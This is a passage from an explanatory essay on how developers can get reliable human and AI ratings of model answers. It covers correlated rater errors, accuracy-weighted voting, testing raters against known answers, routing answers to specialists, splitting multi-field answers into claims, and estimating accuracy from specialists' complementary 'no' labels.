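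Improving individual raters can raise accuracy more than adding votes. When the DeepMind researchers returned to the same pool of people, who were by then more practised, individual ratings were 82.7% accurate, higher than the accuracy of the earlier majority verdict.

AI judges share errors too, even when they come from competing companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

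Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall to shared difficulty, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. Items can be hard for language models without being hard for people, so the true share could be higher. The paper also lists human figures of 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, which makes people look much more independent than the models. This comparison favors people, because the gold label for each item was the majority vote of 100 human annotators, and any mistake that most of them shared counts as the correct answer.

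*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss, with ten AI judges worth 3.51 independent ones. It also shows how this loss can mislead a developer. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, a test that treated every vote as independent found a statistically significant preference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

### Giving better raters more weight

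A natural response is to weight votes by accuracy instead of counting them equally. If raters err independently and each has a known accuracy a, the best weight for a vote is log(a / (1 − a)). A specialist at 90% gets 2.20 and a layperson at 60% gets 0.41, so it takes six laypeople to outvote the specialist. A rater who guesses gets zero, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite verdict.

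The difficulty is finding each rater's accuracy without already knowing the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in medical records, where several observers note the same facts about a patient and no one can say for certain who is right. Their solution is a loop. For raters who are checking a model's answers, it goes like this:

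1. Estimate the chance that each answer is wrong, starting with the share of raters who rejected it.
2. Treating those estimates as true, work out how often each rater rejects wrong answers and how often each accepts correct ones.
3. Re-estimate the chance that each answer is wrong, giving more weight to the raters who now look reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

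In symbols, let μᵢ be the current chance that answer i is wrong, and let yᵢⱼ be 1 if rater j rejected it and 0 otherwise. The second step estimates the share of wrong answers that rater j catches as Σμᵢyᵢⱼ / Σμᵢ, with a matching formula for correct answers. The third step is Bayes' rule. If A is the probability of the observed votes when the answer is wrong, B is their probability when it is correct, and π is the overall share of wrong answers, then

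μᵢ = Aπ / (Aπ + B(1 − π)).

The loop works well when its assumptions hold. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) extended it to estimate the true diagnoses and train a cancer-detection program at the same time. They tested it on real mammograms with simulated radiologists, one expert and seven novices, and measured the chance of ranking a random malignant case above a random benign one. The extended method scored 0.967 and majority voting 0.872. With four real radiologists reading breast MRI scans, the score for the estimated diagnoses improved only from 0.937 to 0.944. The gain may have been smaller because those four were closer in skill, but the simulated novices also made their mistakes independently, which is unrealistic.

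Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) also modelled the difficulty of each item in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. In their model, GLAD, a rater with skill α judges an item with easiness β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)). In one simulation with easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting. On a real task, telling smiles of enjoyment from polite ones, GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts on 78% of photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting.

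In this formula, though, if a rater has any positive skill, difficulty can push their accuracy down towards 50% but not below it. The formula therefore can't represent an item that fools people into doing worse than guessing, such as a confident error about drug doses.

Using a single skill score per rater is another serious limitation when the model is broad. In the first section's example, each rater specializes in exactly one of 20 fields, so all raters have the same overall catch rate and a single-score method will give their votes equal weight.

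Later models let skill vary with the subject. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* deals with raters who each know a different part of the field. In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) represented both raters and images by several numbers instead of one. They asked 40 people per image whether photographs of waterbirds contained a duck. From the votes alone, the model separated the people who could recognise ducks from those who also counted grebes as ducks, and from those who counted both grebes and geese as ducks.

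The richer model, which has more parameters than GLAD, labelled 75.4% of the 240 images correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD. Only 100 of the images showed ducks, so GLAD did little better than answering "no duck" every time, which would have scored 58%. GLAD's single scale of difficulty seems to handle badly the errors that many raters share, such as mistaking grebes for ducks. The richer model handles these errors better but needs more votes to estimate its extra parameters. Clustering the raters also doesn't establish by itself which cluster can identify ducks.

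### How the loop can demote the specialist

In a hypothetical panel, one specialist and four laypeople judge the same 1,000 answers. The specialist is always right. The laypeople share a misconception, so all four are wrong about the same 300 answers and right about the other 700.

Dawid and Skene's loop starts from the majority vote, which the laypeople always win. Measured against those verdicts, each layperson appears 100% accurate and the specialist 70% accurate. The next round gives the laypeople more weight and the specialist less, which leaves the verdicts unchanged, so the loop stops with 300 wrong answers and the raters' reliabilities reversed.

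This happens because the model assumes that raters err independently. If four raters who are each 70% accurate did so, all of them would be wrong about the same answer only 0.8% of the time. Under that assumption, it is much more likely that one specialist is unreliable than that all four raters were wrong together by chance on 300 answers. More answers of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that radiologists' labels are correlated and that some radiologists are better at particular kinds of lesion, but their basic model accounts for neither.

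Real cases are less extreme. If laypeople disagree often enough, their errors no longer look like a consensus, and the specialist's record can recover. Running the loop separately in each field also helps when a field has several specialists who agree. But if only 5% of raters are specialists, a panel of five has none 77% of the time, and weighting its members differently can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

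### Testing raters against known answers

The standard remedy is to mix in test items with gold labels, so that raters' scores don't depend only on each other's votes. Whitehill and colleagues' model can use these labels directly by fixing the known answers and estimating everything else. In the example above, if 20 gold-labelled items were drawn at random, the specialist would get all 20 right and each layperson about 14, which would be enough to reverse the weights.

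Snow and colleagues used gold labels in this way and beat simple voting by 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task. They calibrated with gold labels for 19 out of every 20 items, many more than a developer would normally have.

The test has to cover every field, because a good score in contract law is weak evidence of skill in cardiology. Thirty items are usually enough to tell a rater who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. At that rate, 20 fields need 600 items, all of which specialists have to write and check. Testing 200 raters in every field takes 120,000 judgements before any real work begins. Testing each rater only in the field they say they know takes 6,000, but it misses any knowledge they didn't mention.

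The test also needs enough misleading items. If only three of the 30 are misleading, a layperson who knows the ordinary material can miss all three and still score 90%. Somebody therefore has to collect misleading items on purpose, which requires knowing in advance which errors laypeople miss. The gold labels can also be wrong. If a test had as many disputed answers as the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, it could mark down the specialists it was supposed to find.

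Even perfect gold labels help only if the raters differ in what they know. When Kohli gave the weighting methods the correct answers, they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the AI judges had lost to shared errors. The nine judges were about equally good and made many of the same mistakes, so there was no specialist to give more weight. A human pool that includes a few specialists could gain more from weighting.

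Once a developer knows who is good at what, asking the right specialist takes less work than weighting everybody's votes, because laypeople don't have to judge every item. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that RLHF methods usually treat all feedback as if it came from one person. They trained simulated robots on comparisons from four artificial teachers, each reliable in a different range of situations. Choosing the most expert teacher for each comparison, instead of one at random, raised the average reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a balancing task, though results on the balancing task varied widely between runs. The simulation had access to each teacher's exact expertise, which no developer has with real people.

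## How can each answer reach someone able to judge it?

The easiest way to route answers is to let the raters do it. They list the fields they know when they sign up, or they look at each answer and decide whether to judge it. The developer then needs no test items or records of anyone's accuracy, but the raters have to recognize the limits of their own knowledge.

### Do raters know their own limits?

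Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people whether the word "they" in Reddit comments was plural, referred to one specific person, or was generic, as in "any expert worth their salt". Sixty-six of the participants were native English speakers from Prolific, a site for recruiting paid study participants, and 41 of those had declared a skill in "English language" on the site. These 41 were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the other 25.

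Hartmann suspects that the label was the problem, and doesn't conclude that linguistics is useless for the task. The label probably did not make clear that it meant linguistics, so someone who writes good English could have ticked the box in good faith. Seven local students, whom Hartmann chose for their results in linguistics classes, scored 80.8% even though English was not their first language. With only seven people, that lead could be luck (p = 0.10), and two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which is close to the subject of the test.

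A narrower question, such as whether someone has a linguistics degree, would be easier to answer honestly and to check. But the study admitted only women aged 20 to 27, and Hartmann could not find enough of them on Prolific to require a degree as well. A developer looking for people who know Portuguese tax law would face the same shortage.

Better forms also won't catch people who sincerely overrate themselves. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew various terms, some of them made up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes one experiment. A hundred people rated their knowledge of personal finance in general and of 15 specific terms, including the invented "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more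 people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of what they actually knew.

Warning people that some of the terms were fake did not weaken the link, so those who claimed to know them probably weren't just showing off. An easy quiz on famous US cities also produced the effect. People who had just taken it felt that they knew geography, and were then more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. A rater who has just worked through a run of easy medical questions may be similarly overconfident when a hard one arrives.

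Across 17 studies, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that knowing more about a topic gives people modest protection against claiming false knowledge of it, especially if they also think of themselves as experts. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) found that experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident overall than non-experts, but were at least as sure of their wrong answers as non-experts were of theirs.

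The more worrying rater is therefore probably the keen amateur who has read a lot about hearts, rather than the cardiologist. People in these surveys faced no penalty for false claims, though, and raters who expect someone to check their work may be more careful. The studies also leave out the case that matters most here, in which a specialist in one field decides whether to take work from another field.

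Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts do worse than novices just outside their own field. On this account, the neighbouring field shares much of the vocabulary, so the expert recognises familiar patterns and feels no doubt, while a novice feels lost and goes slowly. Mars expects the effect to be strongest when people must judge quickly and get feedback late, which is true of much rating work.

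The essay is theoretical and presents no new data. Some of the older evidence it cites is also irrelevant. For instance, surgeons recommend surgery far more readily than internists would for the same patient, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate is working in her own field. The prediction would be easy to test by giving cardiologists and laypeople the same answers about lung disease. If Mars is right, sending a heart question to a lung specialist could be worse than sending it to a layperson.

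### Skip it, flag it or rate it anyway

A developer can tell raters to skip an answer outside their field, to rate the parts they understand and add a note, or to rate the whole answer as usual. In December 2024, Google switched from the first rule to the second for some contractors at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic who rated answers from Google's Gemini models.

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on TechCrunch's reading of internal guidance, quotes old guidelines that told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. The new guidelines said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters could now skip a prompt only if essential text was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini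 terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Contractors sometimes had to review technical answers about rare diseases despite having no background in the subject. One objected that the point of skipping was to pass the prompt to someone better.

Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because it asked people to rate only the parts they understood. It is unclear whether the rule is still in force.

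The reply has some merit, because a person who knows no cardiology can still say that an answer rambles or ignores half of the question. But such a person can judge mostly tone, length and layout, and an answer that gives ten times the correct dose of a heart drug can still earn full marks on those. The rating does no harm if the developer records it as a score for style and leaves correctness blank. If the note gets lost and a single overall score goes into an average, the flagging rule is no better than making everybody rate everything.

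Skipping keeps bad labels out of the data, but it also biases the sample, because raters will tend to skip the hard and obscure answers. Suppose raters skip one answer in five, and the model is wrong on 10% of the answers they judge and 40% of the ones they skip. The developer will measure an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 16%. In training, the reward model gets no labels for the kind of answer raters skip, so it has to score those answers using what it learned from easier ones.

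In objecting, the contractor assumed that a skipped prompt goes to somebody else. If it does, skipping is a form of routing. In the example with 20 fields, a rater chosen at random has a 1 in 20 chance of being the right specialist, so on average 19 people skip an answer before it reaches one. If it takes 15 seconds to decide to skip an answer and ten minutes to rate it, the skips add just under five minutes.

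Unfortunately, all 19 of those people have to say no. Suppose that specialists always take answers in their own field, and that everyone else wrongly takes a share w of the answers they see. The share of verdicts that come from specialists is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95w).

If raters overreach on one answer in 20, specialists give 51% of the verdicts, and if they overreach on one in five, specialists give 21%. Even a little overreach has a large effect because so many out-of-field raters see each answer, and the research above suggests that there will be some.

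### Choosing the rater by the question

A developer can instead estimate how reliable each rater would be on each item and send it to the best one. Daniels-Koch and Freedman, whose simulated robots appeared above, set out this approach mathematically. They add a number β (beta) to the Bradley–Terry formula to stand for the rater's reliability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

This β is unrelated to the penalty weight that used the same letter earlier. A rater with a β of zero picks at random, while one with a very high β almost always picks the better option. If A is truly two points better than B, a rater picks A 88% of the time with a β of 1 and 62% of the time with a β of 0.25.

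Earlier work gave each rater one fixed β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β vary with the two items the rater is comparing, so that it is high within the rater's field and falls along a bell curve outside it. They define the expertise problem as choosing both raters and comparisons to make the trained system perform as well as possible, without observing any rater's β.

Their experiments from the previous section solve an easier version in which the program can see every β. The table gives the average final reward over five runs and the standard deviation between runs, and it adds two other ways of choosing which clips of the robot the raters compare:

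| Who judges, and which clips they compare | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater, clips on which reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Best rater, clips on which reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Best rater, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Best rater, a mixture of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe the gain from choosing the best rater as significant on both tasks. On the walking task, the gain is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But on the balancing task it is only 1.7 times its standard error, and with five runs per condition, the gap could easily be chance.

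The bottom two rows of the table address comparisons that fall between the raters' fields. If one clip lies in the first rater's field and the other in the second's, every rater's β is low, and picking the rater with the highest β helps little. Showing raters pairs of similar clips makes this less likely, because both clips then tend to fall in the same field. This may have helped slightly on the walking task but seems to have hurt on the balancing task, possibly because the reward model learns very little from two nearly identical clips. Mixing the two criteria did well on both tasks, but the last three rows are hard to rank because results varied so much between runs.

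A company training a language model could similarly choose training questions that each fall within one field, but its users would still ask questions that span several.

The simulated raters were also easier to work with than people, because their β never falls below zero. At worst they choose at random, whereas laypeople can do worse than chance when an answer is confidently wrong. Choosing the right rater would probably matter even more with such people, since picking one at random would do harm. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest repeating the work with human specialists, or with people who each see only part of the information. Their first attempts at the full problem, without access to β, suggested that it is hard.

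### Learning who knows what

Estimating β is easier when something other than the raters' opinions shows who was right. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, trained a program to play a small version of Pac-Man with advice from eight simulated trainers, whose advice was right between 20% and 90% of the time. The program's estimates of all eight accuracy rates converged on the true values. But the points it collected in the game gave it independent evidence about which moves were good. Developers have no such evidence for medical advice, or at least don't see it in time. The program also estimated only one average accuracy rate per trainer.

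Reliable raters cost more, so the program may also have to decide when they are worth paying for. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a planning problem. In its main example, a program recommends AI conferences to a doctoral student without information about which kinds of paper the student needs. Each day it either makes a recommendation or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than random, and one is almost always right.

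When the program could choose which professor to ask, it learned the value of each kind of paper much more accurately than when it was assigned a professor at random. It also beat a fixed schedule that gathered opinions first and acted on them afterwards, which Freedman and colleagues regard as close to standard RLHF practice. The second result is less impressive than it looks because the fixed schedule based its estimates on the middle professor, who picks the better kind of paper only about 52% of the time even when the two kinds score 8 and 1.

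The most reliable professor is not always the best one to ask. She picks the better paper whether it is slightly or vastly better, so her choices don't reveal the size of the gap. The gap can be estimated from how often a noisier judge picks the better paper, provided that mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, as the formula assumes. With a β of 0.5, for instance, a judge picks the better option 62% of the time when the gap is one point and 97% of the time when it is seven. A layperson who goes by tone makes mistakes for other reasons, so the benefit of noise isn't an argument for hiring worse raters.

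In these experiments the program had each professor's β from the start. Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β from a rater's past choices, but each rater still gets a single β for everything they judge.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove that restriction. They sort questions into fields such as law, mathematics and economics, and give each rater a separate β for each field. Their algorithm then picks the question and the rater together, looking for the combination that most reduces the uncertainty in the reward model. It follows from their formula that the information in one comparison is proportional to

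β²p(1 − p),

where p is the chance that the rater picks A. On a close call p stays near one half, so one verdict from a rater with twice the β is worth four from the other. When one answer is obviously better, a reliable rater is almost certain to pick it, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and her verdict adds almost nothing. Specialists should therefore get the close calls in their field.

Liu, Shi and Sun prove that, under their assumptions, the gap between the trained system and the best possible one shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it. The proof assumes every β is known. In practice, they estimate β from past preferences, and they test this on a conversation dataset that records which rater made each choice. But with 200 raters and 20 fields, there are 4,000 values of β to estimate, and most raters will have judged very little in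 most fields.

Estimating raters' reliability without gold labels is especially hard when there are only two options, the usual format in RLHF. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns a reliability score for each rater while training a language model. The method ranked the raters correctly in all fifteen tests. For a rater whose true reliability was 0.9, its estimates ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 on tasks with more than two options, but it estimated 0.28 on a task with two. A correct ranking is enough to choose the best rater, but deciding how far to trust her verdict requires an accurate estimate of her reliability.

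A separate line of research, called learning to defer, trains a program to decide which items to answer itself and which to hand to somebody else. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes a version in which the program must also choose among several experts, balancing accuracy against cost. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that adding experts can seriously degrade the program's predictions, because it has to work out which expert to trust, a problem that doesn't exist when there is only one. Their remedy picks out, for each training example, an expert who appears both confident and correct.

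Routing is harder still when some specialists are rarely needed. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) deals with cases where a few experts are the best choice for most items. If only 1% of questions need a cardiologist, a router that never picks one is still right 99% of the time, and ordinary training does little to correct this. One approach penalises some mistakes more heavily than others so that the router picks specialists more often.

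*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) comes closer to using real raters. It uses labels that three groups of people gave to small photographs, and treats each group as one expert. The areas of expertise were artificial, because the researchers added errors so that each group was knowledgeable about only four of the ten kinds of object. One kind was outside every group's expertise. The router learned to send photographs to better-suited groups, and the experts it consulted were substantially more accurate than experts chosen at random.

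Many of these methods learn from examples whose correct answers somebody already knows. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), for instance, reduces how often the program must consult experts during training, but it assumes that every training example has a correct label. Developers overseeing a broad model are short of such labels. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a harder and more realistic situation where the experts have backlogs and the router learns how accurate they are from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases.

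A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by having a program sort questions by field and a person check raters' degrees and licences. The program needs example questions labelled by topic, but it doesn't need their correct answers, and almost anybody can tell that a question about capital gains is about tax. This approach loses the finer detail in β, such as which cardiologists know most about heart rhythm, but it needs far less data.

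### What an imperfect router achieves

Such a program will sometimes pick the wrong field. If it is right 85% of the time in the 20-field example, raters catch

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.84

of the wrong answers. That leaves 32 wrong answers accepted per 1,000, compared with 96 under random assignment and 20 under perfect routing. A fairly crude router therefore gets most of the benefit. If Mars is right about neighbouring fields, the misrouted answers would do worse than 50%, but even if raters caught only 30% of the errors in them, the total would fall only to 81%.

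Routing works better still if specialists can send back misrouted answers. Suppose the router picks the right field 85% of the time on each try, and specialists notice and return 80% of the answers misrouted to them. If the router gets one more try at those, the share of answers that reach a specialist in the right field rises from 85% to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 95%.

| How answers reach raters | Verdicts from specialists | Errors caught | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 |
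|---|---|---|---|
| At random, and everyone rates what they get | 5% | 52% | 96 |
| At random, with skipping; others wrongly take 20% | 21% | 58% | 83 |
| At random, with skipping; others wrongly take 5% | 51% | 71% | 59 |
| At random, with skipping; others wrongly take 1% | 84% | 84% | 33 |
| Router that is right 85% of the time | 85% | 84% | 32 |
| The same router, with returns; others wrongly take 20% | 95% | 88% | 24 |

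Raters who wrongly take 20% of the out-of-field answers they see do badly when they pick from a random stream but well behind a router, because the router sends them far fewer out-of-field answers. Without a router, they would have to wrongly take only about 1% to match the router alone. The last row is somewhat optimistic, because the router will probably misroute a question it has already misrouted.

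All these figures depend on each field having enough specialists for its questions. If a field attracts 20% of the questions and has 5% of the raters, its specialists can judge only a quarter of its answers in the time available. The rest must wait, go to less suitable raters, or stay unrated. Evaluators could sensibly use the formula from Liu, Shi and Sun to choose which quarter the specialists see.

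### Hiring the specialists

AI companies have been recruiting more specialists for this work. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which recounts WIRED's reporting, says Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023. GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them, and Tom's Hardware notes that they needed a master's degree or a doctorate. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also reportedly shifted from generalist to specialist annotators in 2025.

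A rater's advanced degree helps only if the work is in that field. The super raters included writers and teachers, and it is unclear whether the rule against skipping applied to them. If it did, and nothing else matched prompts to raters' expertise, Google was paying many specialists to rate answers they could judge only as laypeople.

GlobalLogic paid its own super raters $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors paid $18 to $22 for the same work. Outlook Business reports that generalists earned even less, although their tasks were becoming more complex. These rates are far below the $150 an hour that Mercor offered finance experts or the $400 that a civil rights attorney could get by late 2026.

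An attorney who charges $400 an hour can be cheaper than laypeople who charge $15. A ten-minute verdict from her costs about $67. In the previous section's example, it took about 40 independent laypeople to match one specialist, and their ten-minute verdicts would cost $100 in total. The attorney is poor value only on questions that laypeople already judge well or that fall outside her field.

Insecure jobs also make routing harder. Goreja reports that more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Some blamed their complaints about pay and conditions, while one says the only explanation was a "ramp-down on the project". When raters leave, the developer can no longer use what it has learned about their reliability and has to test their replacements from scratch.

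## What if an answer spans more fields than any one specialist knows?

Routing works only if each answer can go to a specialist who can judge all of it. Suppose a patient has depression and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. A model recommends an antidepressant and an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. A psychiatrist can judge the first drug and a cardiologist the second, but neither is an expert on the whole plan, and even a perfect router can send it to only one of them.

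In the running example, the share of errors that one specialist catches falls from 90% to 70% when an answer covers two fields equally. With four fields it falls to 60%, not much better than the 50% caught by a rater who knows none of them. The simulated raters in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's work had the same trouble with comparisons that fell between their fields.

### Splitting the answer into claims

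An obvious remedy is to divide the answer among specialists. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for holding AI systems to standards of honesty, suggests evaluating each claim in a statement individually. Its example is the statement that it will rain in New York but not in San Francisco, which contains one claim about each city. For an answer that spans medicine and law, a person or a program would list the claims, label each by field and send it to a specialist in that field. The answer would pass if every claim passed.

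If every error lies inside a single claim, this brings the catch rate back to 90%, however many fields the answer covers. But it gives specialists more chances to reject something correct. If they wrongly reject 2% of correct claims, a fully correct answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of failing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, because splitting improves accuracy but adds noise that can make checking harder.

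The survey also found no criterion, in the work it covers, for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. The weather example is easy because the statement is true exactly when both halves are true. But "this plan is safe" doesn't follow from "this drug is safe" and "that drug is safe".

### Sound parts, unsafe combination

The plan for the patient with depression has this problem if the antidepressant is an SSRI, a very common type. In *Concomitant Use of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors With Oral Anticoagulants*, Rahman, Platt and colleagues (2024) compared 42,190 atrial fibrillation patients who had major bleeding with about 1.16 million matched controls. Taking an SSRI with an anticoagulant was associated with a 33% higher risk of major bleeding than taking the anticoagulant alone. The risk was highest in the first few months and much lower after six.

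Both drugs may still be the right choice, because strokes and untreated depression are dangerous too. But somebody has to weigh the bleeding risk and decide how to watch for it. If the plan doesn't mention that risk, a cardiologist who reads only the anticoagulant line and a psychiatrist who reads only the SSRI line can each be right to approve their line, and the patient still gets an unsafe plan.

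Other combinations can stop a drug from working. According to *Concurrent Antidepressant Use and Metastasis Risk Among Women Receiving Tamoxifen*, some antidepressants strongly inhibit the enzyme that activates tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. Doctors worry that this reduces tamoxifen's benefit, though the question isn't settled.

Official clinical guidelines divide medicine in much the same way, with one document per disease. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, had a general practitioner and two pharmacists check the drugs recommended in 12 British guidelines against each other. Drugs from the type 2 diabetes guideline had 133 potentially serious interactions with drugs from the 12 guidelines, those from the heart failure guideline had 111, and those from the depression guideline had 89. The diabetes guideline mentioned two of its interactions,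 and the heart failure guideline mentioned none.

"Potentially serious" describes how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is. These guidelines also date from 2006 to 2011, so current ones may do better. Still, the missing knowledge was readily available, since the panel found the interactions in the British National Formulary, the reference book that most British clinicians use.

For drugs, a good remedy is to give a pharmacist the whole list. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, which a pharmacist can check in a reference book. A contract or a building design has no such book of dangerous combinations, and may have no profession that specialises in them. Each specialist should at least see the whole answer, even when judging only one part. A psychiatrist who sees the anticoagulant in the answer may well remember the bleeding risk.

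*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many errors come from combining material. It describes an AI system of the same name that analyses data, searches the scientific literature and writes reports. Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three of the system's reports. They found 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together.

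These percentages imply that 19 interpretive statements contained 8 of the 21 errors. The sample is small, and the interpretive statements combined two kinds of evidence rather than two specialists' fields. But if errors in other answers were split the same way, specialists who caught 90% of the errors in the other statements and checked none of the interpretive ones would catch only 56% of all errors.

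Splitting an answer can also remove the evidence of an error. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a language model rewrite summaries of books and television episodes, reordering the events to imply a different story. In one example, a man was violent before a breakup, but the reordered version makes his violence look like a reaction to the woman's outing with somebody else.

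FActScore, a method that splits a text into small facts and checks each one separately, scored 50.45 at telling true summaries from misleading ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o mini, the language model used for the checking, scored 64.23 when it read the whole text instead. That model is long out of date, and current models would probably do much better with the whole text. A better model would help FActScore less, because splitting the text removes most of the information about order.

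Even a perfect check of every step in a proof can leave open whether it proves what was claimed. In 2026 OpenAI produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory from particle physics, exists as well-defined mathematics. A computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that their review committee's hard question was whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was at first a bit too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

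### Asking specialists what they can rule out

Yin and colleagues propose partitioned human supervision, which requires much less of each specialist. A cardiologist who can't tell what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. Her judgement is a complementary label, which rules out one option without identifying the right one.

Researchers had already studied complementary labels as a way to save money. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) points out that answering a yes-or-no question is much easier than finding the right label in a long list. Yin and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, want to use these labels for questions that no single expert could answer.

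The method needs multiple-choice questions with K options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer does the following:

1. Pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in her field.
2. If she says yes, record her option as the correct answer. This is a full label.
3. If she says no, record her option as wrong. This is a complementary label.
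4. Compare the label with the model's answer.

If the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out, it was wrong. If it chose another option, it may have been right or wrong, so evaluators often can't tell which from a single "no". But they can estimate the model's accuracy from the "no" labels on many questions.

Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of "no" items on which the model avoids the option ruled out. When the model is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist's option is equally likely to be any of those, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). That gives

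q = A + (1 − A)(1 − 1/(K − 1)) = (A + K − 2) / (K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Yin and colleagues show that this is a special case of a more general result from *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018).

Suppose there are four options and 1,000 "no" labels, and the model avoids the ruled-out option 930 times. Then q is 0.93, and A is 3 × 0.93 − 2 = 0.79. Using q as the accuracy would greatly overstate the model's performance, because even a model that guessed at random would avoid the ruled-out option 75% of the time.

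### What a "no" is worth

The correction multiplies the sampling noise in q by K − 1. In the example, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is

3 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 1000),

or about 2.4 percentage points. With 1,000 full labels it would be 1.3 points. To match the precision of a set of full labels, a developer needs

1 + (K − 2) / A

times as many complementary ones, which is about 3.5 times as many here. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many. A randomly chosen "no" exposes a wrong answer only one time in 15 when there are 16 options, and a weak model makes the price higher still.

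The "yes" answers help because each is a full label. If the developer asks one random specialist about each of 1,000 four-option questions, about 250 will say yes and 750 will say no. If the AI system is 79% accurate, the standard error is 2.6 points for an estimate from the "yes" answers alone and 2.8 points for one from the "no" answers alone. Yin and colleagues average the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard error). Here the weights are 54% and 46%, and the combined standard error is 1.9 points. They also derive a maximum-likelihood estimate, which gave almost the same results in their tests.

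A developer who wants to test only one model can manage with far fewer specialist answers. If the model answers that an illness is cardiovascular, the developer can ask the cardiologist instead of a random specialist. If specialists are right about their fields, as the method assumes, her yes or no settles whether the model was correct, so one question is as useful as a full label. A different model will give different answers, though, and the developer would have to go back to the specialists, whereas labels from randomly chosen specialists can be reused for any number of later models.

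### How well the estimates did

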